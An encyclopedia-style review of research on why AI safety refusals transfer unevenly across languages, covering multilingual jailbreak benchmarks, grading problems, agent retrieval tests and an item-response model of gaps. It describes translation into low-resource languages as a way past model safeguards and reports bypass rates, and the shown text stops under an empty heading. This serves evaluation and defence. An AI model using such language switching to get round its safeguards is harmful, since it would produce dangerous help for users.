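# Uneven transfer of AI safety behaviour across languages and cultures

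## How safety behaviour gets into a model, and where language and culture come in

Uneven transfer of safety behaviour means that an AI model tends to follow its safety rules more closely in some languages and cultural settings than in others. The research mainly concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train these models further to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and answer the rest. Published work on this further training mostly uses English. *Transfer* occurs when a model learns a behaviour in one language or setting and also shows it in another where nobody trained it to. A company that offers a single model worldwide relies on a good deal of transfer.

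### From a written rule to a refusal

A model is first trained on web text, before anyone teaches it what to refuse. It learns most of what it can do in Thai or Hausa at this stage, from however much text the web has in those languages. The developer then works from a *specification*, the written rules and examples that set out how a model or moderation system should behave. One rule might be to decline requests for help in committing fraud but to answer questions about how frauds work, with sample questions on both sides of the line. Culture can enter at this point, before any safety training data exist, because someone chose the rules and the samples that illustrate them.

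A document changes a model only when the developer turns it into training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) names the usual techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that second model. In constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, using a written list of principles. In safety fine-tuning, which is simpler, the developer continues the training on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. In red teaming, testers try to get harmful answers from the model, and the developer can use the failures as new training material. Much of this depends on annotated data and human feedback, which, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out, many languages lack. Ratings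 also depend on the rater's language and upbringing. Someone who can't read Yoruba can't rate a Yoruba answer, and Yoruba readers with different upbringings may disagree about whether an answer is insulting.

Building a safety dataset involves many decisions. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages. They took 14 categories of crime from the scheme behind Llama Guard, Meta's system for labelling harmful text, and had language models write requests for each category in each language. They kept only the requests that two separate labelling systems both marked as harmful. An open model instructed to refuse then wrote the preferred answer to each request, and a version of that model with its refusals removed wrote the rejected one. After further checks, they had more than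 4,000 triples per language, each containing a request, a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer.

They trained on these triples with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no second model to score the answers. Its standard formula gives each triple a penalty, which training tries to make small:

penalty = −log σ( β · [ log( p(r|x) / p₀(r|x) ) − log( p(h|x) / p₀(h|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, r the refusal and h the harmful answer; p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ the probability given by a frozen copy made at the start of training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model has to stay to the copy. The penalty falls as training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The formula has no term for language. If every x is in English, training acts directly only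 on English text, and any change in Latvian has to come through whatever parts of the model handle both languages.

People did little of the judging in RefusEU. They audited 1,200 samples and found a valid refusal in every one, but the Llama Guard categories and automatic labels determined what counted as harmful. RefusEU machine-translated its Polish seed examples into the other languages, so all twelve languages share one list of crimes. Every preferred answer is a refusal, so these triples alone give a model no example of a harmless request that it should answer.

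A developer may surround the finished model with a *content filter*, a separate system that labels text as harmful or not. A *guard model*, such as Llama Guard, is a content filter built on a language model. Filters make two kinds of error. *Over-enforcement* means removing or flagging text that the rules allow, and *under-enforcement* means leaving up or missing text that they forbid. A filter reflects the language and culture of its own training data. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) describe guard models as built from mainly English data and reflecting Western norms. When a chatbot declines a request, the user usually can't tell whether the model or the filter was responsible.

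The last step is testing, and a developer may never learn of a failure in a language that nobody tested. The basic measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests that a model declines. It is informative only when researchers report it separately for harmful and harmless requests. Declining a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. The *unsafe-response rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer; papers also call it the attack, jailbreak or bypass success rate. This rate and the refusal rate for harmful requests may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a garbled or irrelevant answer.

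Few research teams can read thousands of answers in a dozen languages, so many use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades whether another model's answer is safe. The judge may itself be weaker in some languages than in others. Some test requests are plain translations from English, while others are *localised prompts*, which researchers have rewritten to fit a country's people, places and customs.

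### Which languages are low-resource

A *low-resource language* is one with little text or few tools available for training. The most widely used classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure plain text, and the number of entries in two research catalogues to measure labelled data, which is text that people have annotated for some task.

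| Class | Nickname | Share of languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 88.17% | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 8.93% | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 0.76% | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 1.13% | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 0.72% | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
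| 5 | The Winners | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

The number of people who speak a language does not predict its resource class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Polish, with 40 million, in class 4. It lists Tajik, with 8.4 million, in class 1 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in class 3. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, which has 18 million. Dutch has some 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while Somali has 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

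The classes are rough because the method counts every dataset equally, whatever its size, and the data are several years old. Other researchers redrew the classes in 2022. Class 5 still held only seven languages, and English was an outlier even among those, according to *Shoulders of Giants* (2024).

A more recent measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly use in a model's initial training. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that English accounts for 41.06% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, but warns that language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers. For Japanese the figures are 5.6% and 1.5%, for Chinese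 5.6% and 14.3%, and for Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%. Developers filter and reweight this material before they use it, so the page share is only a rough guide to what any particular model learned from.

Studies also differ in which languages they call low-resource. The RefusEU experiments put Polish in the low-resource group, together with Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, although Polish is in class 4. Other work applies the label to Tajik and Bashkir, both in class 1. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore concern the language of a large EU state with an active research community, or a language with hardly any labelled data.

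### How much of the safety work is in English

English dominates safety data much more than it dominates the web. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 openly available datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and one each was in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. The broadest of these covered 106 languages and consisted of automatic translations from English.

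About half of the datasets in the review were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. The work is concentrated at a few institutions, with Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI each contributing to 15 datasets. Röttger and colleagues counted only open datasets, so their figures leave out any that large developers keep in-house, which could be more or less multilingual.

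Safety research is also skewed towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English was studied about ten times as often as Chinese. The gap between the number of papers on English and on other languages grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied, so readers could easily mistake a finding about English for one about models in general. Developers described safety training and red teaming in several languages for only 5 of 20 leading models with wide language coverage.

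Even safety research that aims to go beyond English focuses mostly on high-resource languages. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 89.7% of the multilingual safety datasets include at least one class 5 language (the highest resource level), and 7.7% include one from class 0 (the lowest). Many of the datasets are English tests that were machine-translated without changing which harms they cover. Many papers also don't specify which regional variety they tested, an omission that matters more for culture than for grammar, so the reviewers had to count varieties such as British and Indian English as one language.

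### A rule that does not carry over, and a rule that does not fit

Two different things can go wrong, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write messages that will frighten a former partner into coming back. Declining is right in both London and Lagos. If the chatbot declines in English but writes the messages in Yoruba, the rule is sound but the behaviour has failed to transfer. The fix is to train it on more Yoruba examples or with a method that makes better use of the English ones.

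A model's safety behaviour can carry over to another language even when the specification behind it doesn't fit local norms. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which can be a slur in South-East Asia. A filter whose examples of abuse come from the United States will treat the word as a fruit, even after a flawless translation of its training data into Malay. Fixing this means changing the rule or its examples, which requires somebody who knows the place. A model can also be too strict, declining to discuss something that people in a country talk about freely. These mismatches can arise without a change of language, since people in Singapore and Nigeria often write to chatbots in English.

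A list of slurs drawn up in one country is in practice part of the rule "remove slurs", because a specification consists of rules and examples, and a model or filter learns largely from the examples. One could object that the rule is fine everywhere and only the list fell short, but nearly every rule is universal when stated that generally. Real cases often mix the two faults. In *Translating Safety*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) describe multilingual safety as "reconciling global harms and unique local contexts", which fairly describes why neither repair is enough alone.

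The repairs can also conflict. Better transfer spreads a specification more faithfully, including the parts that suit only the place where it was written. And a difference in refusal rates between two countries is not enough on its own to tell which fault is present, or whether there is one at all, since a model that follows local norms well should behave differently in some cases.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

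The simplest studies give a model the same request in many languages and compare the answers. This measures the size of the difference but reveals little about its cause. To look for the cause inside the model, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They search for a *harmfulness direction*, a direction in those activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and check whether it still separates them in languages where the model fails to refuse. Training experiments vary the language of the safety data and keep everything else as constant as possible, so they test most directly whether English training is enough. All these studies usually take the safety rule as given, so they provide evidence about whether it fails to transfer.

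Researchers check whether the rule fits by surveying people in different countries about what they find offensive and comparing the answers with what models do. Tests of content filters can provide evidence of either fault, depending on whether the test texts are translations or local writing. Audits of public chatbots test the model, the filter and the rules together, as users encounter them, but don't show which part failed. Facebook's moderation in Myanmar and Ethiopia is an older record of what happened outside the laboratory when a company applied its written rules to languages and conflicts far from its headquarters.

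## Tests that put the same request in many languages

The simplest test of transfer starts with a fixed list of harmful requests, usually in English. Researchers translate the list, send every version to the same model and grade the answers for safety. Since the requests are the same in every language, a higher rate of unsafe responses in Swahili than in English should come from how the model handles Swahili. In practice, the translation and grading also vary by language, and either can create or hide a gap between languages.

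Many studies take their requests from English test sets such as HarmBench and AdvBench. They mostly use machine translation, and some have native speakers check the result. They usually translate the whole request, though *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes newer tests that translate only part of it.

The measured success rate of an attack can depend more on the grader than on the language. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages to each of three models and graded the 150 answers in three ways. A grader that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successful attacks (96.0%), a fine-tuned model counted 94 (62.7%), and a third grader counted 4 (2.7%). Many of the answers neither refused nor helped. Vicuna, an older open chatbot, translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 answers. A grader that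 counts everything except a refusal as harmful will therefore show a large gap between languages even when the model only misunderstood the task.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 study of deliberate misuse, Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's refusals for 79% of them, according to Lemofouet and colleagues.

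*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The paper separated an intentional scenario, in which someone combines translation with instructions meant to defeat the model's safeguards, from an unintentional one, in which a person asks in their own language and gets an unsafe answer that an English speaker would not have got. Harmful answers were about three times as common in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. This gap is a question of fairness as well as security, because it also affects people who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

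XSafety, from Wang and colleagues, covered more kinds of harm, with 28,000 items on 14 safety issues in ten languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) used it to test GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and all four were much less safe in other languages than in English. Bengali, Hindi and Japanese had the worst results. The paper attributes this to how little text in these languages was in the models' pretraining data, although Joshi and colleagues put Japanese in their top class for available data. A better-worded prompt closed some of the gap, cutting the unsafe rate in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%, so the model must already have been able to give safer answers in Russian.

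Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models give more harmful answers and follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes a way to separate these two effects by measuring the share of answers that are relevant, then the share of relevant answers that are harmful. If 60% of answers in a language are relevant and half of those are harmful, the overall unsafe-response rate is 30%. Improving the model's command of the language without changing anything else could make it more dangerous, raising that rate to as much as 50% if every answer became relevant.

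Other early studies covered more languages. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) translated AdvBench into 74 languages, tested four models, and counted invalid answers separately. On S-Eval, a test set cited in Mustafa and Wu's review of safety benchmarks, safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. Developers have since replaced the models in these early studies, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Later tests examined whether the pattern persisted.

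### Ten models in 79 languages

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the widest test so far, which compared English with 78 low-resource languages across ten models. The requests came from five existing sets, including MultiJail, and covered 14 categories of harm. Commercial machine translation produced the non-English versions, people checked samples of them, and an automated grader labelled the answers. The test produced more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 prompts per model and language. Some prompts were controversial or harmless and served as comparisons.

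Welo Data sorts the models into four groups. In the most vulnerable group, the unsafe-response rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points from English to the low-resource languages. It rose by about 15 points in the second group and by 6 to 9 in the third. The last group had a gap of under 6 points because its models were unsafe in every language, including English, so a small gap does not by itself show that a model is safe.

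Language family predicted the results well. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. These are odds, not rates, so if a quarter of answers in the Indo-European group were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be about 35–39%. Word order, the only grammatical feature the researchers tested, made no meaningful difference. They think the families differ because models have seen more text in some than in others. That is plausible, but the quality of machine translation also varies by family, and poor translation in Nilo-Saharan languages could produce part of the same pattern. Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation, reports high agreement between its grader and human experts but gives no figure.

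A 2026 study, also of ten models in 79 languages, used a narrower count. The two accounts may describe the same experiment, so readers shouldn't take them as independent confirmation of each other. For each model the study counted only requests that the model had handled safely in English:

rate in language L = (requests safe in English but unsafe in L) / (requests safe in English)

If a model handles 90 of 100 requests safely in English but answers 27 of those 90 unsafely in another language, its rate of failure to transfer is 27/90, or 30%. The calculation leaves out the other ten requests because the model already failed them in English, so they can't show a failure to transfer. In the study, mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, and the failures were concentrated in certain language families.

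This measure suits the question of transfer better than a plain comparison of two rates, but it only counts changes for the worse, so requests answered unsafely in English and safely in L don't affect it. Models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. A model that gives unsafe answers at random 20% of the time in every language has no language gap, yet 20% of the requests it answered safely in English will get an unsafe answer in L. Some part of a conditioned rate may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, and sending the English requests a second time would show how much.

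The study finds no stable ranking of the ten models. One reason to expect this is that each model is scored only on the requests it handles safely in English, so each in effect takes a different test. Suppose two models behave identically in L, giving unsafe answers to 10% of 60 blatant requests and 50% of 40 borderline ones. The first model handles all 100 safely in English, so its conditioned rate is (6 + 20)/100, or 26%. The second handles only the 60 blatant ones safely in English, so its rate is 6/60, or 10%. The second model looks better at transfer because its English safety is worse. With real models, the mix of languages and harms also matters. A model can do well in one language family and badly in another, so a different selection would change the order. Anyone choosing a chatbot for Hausa speakers needs its rates in Hausa and English more than its average ranking.

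### One small model, and the trouble with Yoruba

A test of this kind can also be quick to run. The whole experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) took about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad translated 100 requests from HarmBench into five languages with an open translation model and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. A small version of Llama Guard labelled the answers. He left the 25 copyright requests out of the results because they measured ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. That left 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which come with a passage of background text.

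| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Together, the five languages had 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), while English had none out of 75. If the true rates were equal, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be 0.0013, according to a one-sided Fisher exact test. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that, because the same 75 requests were asked in each of the five languages, so the 375 answers aren't independent. Gaikwad warns against relying on any single percentage. For the contextual requests in Yoruba, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. He calls the experiment an existence proof, and it can't distinguish a failure of safety training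 from a bad translation or an error by the guard model.

Gaikwad takes the gap between the 79% found in 2023 and 9.3% as a sign that developers have absorbed some of the early findings. The comparison is weak because the model, the requests and the grader all differ, and another test of the same Llama model casts further doubt on it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested the model on 572 translated harmful requests in each of 14 languages, then translated the answers back into English for grading by WildGuard, another guard model. In Yoruba the model complied with 82.9% of the requests, whereas Gaikwad found 7 unsafe answers in 75, or 9.3%. Some of the difference may come from the grading, since a muddled answer that contains no refusal can look like compliance but will pass as safe if the grader looks for harmful content.

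Back-translation can also lower the measured rate of successful attacks. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), a judge that read a Claude Sonnet model's Yoruba answers directly marked 41.9% of them as successful attacks. An English judge marked 14.3% after the same answers were run through Google Translate. Without Yoruba readers, it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) put 400 openly harmful requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin to six models and examined whether the models understood them. The models rejected up to 69% of the requests in English but as few as none in Yoruba, which the researchers attribute to a failure to understand the requests. Aya 101, an open model explicitly trained on African languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. The attack success rate still rose for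 most of the models in the two Nigerian languages, by 23 percentage points in Yoruba for GPT-4o Mini, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the drop in refusals. Someone has to read the answers to tell whether a model with a refusal rate of zero is complying with the requests or failing to understand them.

### Newer open models

Results published in October 2026 suggest that some developers have nearly closed the gap between languages, at least for plainly translated requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives unsafe-response rates by language for eight leading open models. Across nine languages, including Albanian, Amharic, Bengali, Bosnian and Bulgarian, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 0.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.1% to 2.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. In the same languages, they ranged from 2.5% (Bosnian) to 14.0% (Bengali) for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model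 and from 7.8% (Amharic) to 25.8% (Albanian) for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

Olmo's rates don't consistently follow the amount of text available in each language. Amharic has far less text on the web than Arabic, yet Olmo's rate is 7.8% in Amharic and 13.9% in Arabic. The model may refuse more in Amharic or understand less, and it's impossible to tell which from the rates alone. English isn't always the safest language either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports 22 model configurations that did worse in English than in low-resource languages. The low rates for Qwen and gpt-oss show that not every current model has a large gap on every translated test. However, those rates are for translated requests, and localised prompts can give different results.

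### When the request, the web page and the answer differ in language

Chatbots now often look things up before they answer, so a conversation can involve several languages, as when a user writes in Hindi about a page in English. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models in seven languages, varying the language of each part separately. In their setup, a user sends a harmful request with a web address, and the model can either decline to fetch the page or fetch and read it and then decline to help.

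The researchers used 296 harmful requests, each with a page that directly assisted the harm. They first changed only the language of the request and kept the page in English. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the requests in other languages, and every model's average was higher in the other languages than in English. The models differed in what they did after fetching the page.

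| Models | Page fetched: English | Page fetched: Chinese, Hindi | Page fetched: lower-resource | Harmful after fetching: English | Harmful after fetching: Chinese, Hindi | Harmful after fetching: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14 billion parameters) | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two larger open models (27–31 billion) | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
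| Four closed models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

The lower-resource languages here are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. With an Igbo request, Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page 77.4% of the time, up from 21.3% in English, and 79.9% of its answers after fetching were harmful, up from 44.4%. The product of the two rates, a rough estimate of the chance that a harmful request ends in a harmful answer, rose from about 9% to 62%. In Swahili, Llama-3.2-3B fetched almost every page, but only 10.8% of its answers were harmful, so the same estimate fell from about 26% in English to 11%. Nawal and colleagues found that the drop in the small models' harm rates came mainly from requests those models failed to understand.

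The four closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. When the researchers replaced the harmful instructions with harmless requests for a summary, the models fetched about 95% of the pages in both languages. For harmful requests, they fetched 39.1% in English and 73.3% in Igbo, so they weren't simply fetching more of everything in Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain the rise either. With only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check for meaning, the average increase across ten models was 23.3 percentage points, compared with 27.5 for the full set.

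Changing the language of the page had much less effect than changing the language of the request. Translating only the page and keeping the request in English caused no consistent rise in harm in the eight models that could be compared fairly. The language of the answer mattered more than the language of the page. Requiring the four closed models to answer in the page's language instead of English raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

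The fetching results are the most reliable part of this study, because a log records whether a model fetched a page and no grader has to interpret it. The harm rates depend on GPT-4o as judge, which agreed exactly with a native-speaking annotator on 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. For the lower-resource languages, the checks relied on back-translation and other automated judges. An automated audit of harmless answers from the small models in Chinese and Hindi found that only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable.

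*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and found that using other languages did not consistently make them more willing to help with harmful tasks.

### Joint tests by governments

Most of these studies come from universities, companies or individuals with few native speakers to call on, whereas government institutes have more. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) gave a first account of a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) published the full report as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

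The institutes started with 699 English requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model override its instructions. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new items, although some languages have only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, then answered the requests. The report labels them A and B without identifying which is which.

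The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. Because an answer can fail for irrelevance and the sets include some harmless requests, this rate can't be directly converted into an unsafe-response rate. The mean was 85.1% for model A and 73.7% for model B. English was generally slightly ahead, and every other language came within about 10–15% of it. Attempts to override instructions had the worst results, with acceptability of around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8% for model A and 14% for model B. These gaps are far smaller than the early studies suggest, but the exercise included more high-resource languages and a different mix of requests.

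Human annotators made the final judgements behind every reported rate, so the exercise is also a useful check on automated grading. The LLM judge's grades differed from theirs on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful content, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. Errors of this size are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Vij and colleagues describe their findings as indicative because they tested only two models, with a small pool of annotators and a single run per language.

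Canada's institute, which handled the Cantonese tests, found that unacceptable answers were no more frequent than in English, although the content of the answers often differed. It also found that some requests, even when translated accurately, were no longer harmful in Canada. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired there, so helping with the request would not have broken Canadian law.

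The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, cited the exercise in July 2026. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) accepts that safety training can weaken in other languages, particularly lower-resource ones, and treats this as something to test for when a model might help with weapons or cyberattacks. The same network of institutes has since run a third joint exercise, which tests agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (UK AI Security Institute, *International joint testing exercise*).

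## What a gap in refusal rates can and cannot show

Researchers usually find more unsafe answers when they translate safety tests into low-resource languages. The cause could be weak safety training, bad translation, faulty grading or chance. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate these causes with a statistical model from educational testing. They also found a sizeable group of models that gave more unsafe answers in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

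They sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

### Models that were less safe in English

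The unsafe-response rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok (xAI), all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Most of that difference came from the versions that answer without a reasoning step, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models were closer to the pattern in earlier studies, often having their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

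The share is similar, 6 of 16, when counted by model, which avoids treating four settings of one model as independent evidence. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its reversal is a difference between small numbers. A reversed gap does not make a model safe in the other language. Grok's rate in Bengali, 12.3%, is nearly twice the overall rate of the worst GPT configuration, 6.6%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,080 items from XSafety, with six new languages and 53 configurations. Again, 22 configurations were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail or to Grok, though which models show it depends on the requests. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to coercive control of women, shows a different kind of exception. Across its nine languages,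 refusals were least common in Chinese, the language with the most resources, while Hebrew had one of the highest refusal rates.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. The requests in both datasets were originally written in English, so they may lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues reply that every model received the same translations, yet Grok and GPT moved in opposite directions. That is a good reason to doubt that translation explains everything, although models could react differently to awkward wording.

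### A formula that separates the causes

In an exam, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Item response theory estimates both from a large table of right and wrong answers. Here the models take the place of pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ( α · [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

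P(safe) is the probability of a safe answer, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The terms in the first bracket describe the model, and those in the second describe the request. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The right repair depends on which term is causing the gap.

| Term | Meaning | What a developer would look at |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general level of safety | Its safety training as a whole |
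| δ | How far this model departs from that level in this language | Its safety training in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Training examples for this type of request |
| γ | How much harder the language is for all models | Training data in the language, or a translator or grader that is poor throughout |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language | The translation, then training examples of this harm in this language |
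| α | How sharply the request separates safer from less safe models | The test itself, since a request with a low α reveals little |

In an invented example, α is 1, θ is 2 and every other term is 0, so the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In another language, where γ is 0.3 and τ is 1.2, the probability is σ(2 − 1.5), or 0.62.

If all of τ came from a bad translation, correcting the translation would raise the probability to 0.85. Removing the language-wide difficulty instead would raise it only to 0.69. Another model could have the same 0.62 probability with γ and τ at zero and δ at −1.5, and it would need more safety training in that language. Comparing 0.88 with 0.62 is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

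Telling them apart takes many models and many requests. If every model fails on one request in Bengali, the estimate of τ for that request rises, whereas if one model does badly on most Bengali requests, its δ falls. Some ambiguity remains because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests whose difficulty changed little between languages and held their τ values close to zero. This usually worked in simulations, but it failed when translation made half of all requests harder. About 60% of the 40 chosen were then among the harder ones, which is worse than picking at random. Widespread translation damage could therefore be mistaken for a language that is harder overall.

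The formula predicts reasonably well. Its score is the chance that it gives a safe response a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. For a language left out of the fitting, the formula scored 0.875, against 0.701 for a prediction from each model's average rate. For a family of models left out, it scored 0.834, while a simple table of how often other models handled each request safely in each language scored 0.863. The formula is more useful for finding out where a gap comes from than for forecasting how a new developer's models will behave.

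### Faults in the test items

A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful. Native speakers rated the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail, a dataset whose creators had described it as natively translated. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in all. Six of the 40 were among the 50 translations with the most extreme τ values, compared with about two expected by chance. In one Bengali item, slang for starting a car without its key had become "warm a car", and in another, illegal drugs had become medicine. GPT-5.2 marked only 42.9% of the answers to the Bengali car request as safe, but because the request was mistranslated, that figure is very weak evidence about safety in Bengali.

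Across the whole dataset, however, translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variance in τ. Most of the translations are good enough that their quality can't explain the usual variation in τ, but a few bad ones produce some of the largest gaps. A developer who used τ to list the most dangerous requests in Bengali would partly be listing translation errors. The Swahili and Javanese translations have only automatic scores, not ratings by native speakers. In these two languages, τ was larger than the language-wide difficulty for 34% and 44% of requests respectively, compared with 17–27% in the other seven.

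A perfect translation can still refer to something foreign. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned the FBI or the US Social Security number. Five of the 12 also came across differently, for instance as less threatening or more formal. Since the speakers examined only extreme cases, we can't tell whether mismatches are more common among them than among ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues describe cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor.

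GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests (14.3%) as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. These ratings had no significant correlation with τ, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gaps between languages. But it does distort the refusal rates, because refusing the credit card question counts as safe behaviour when it is over-refusal.

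### Errors by the judge, and chance

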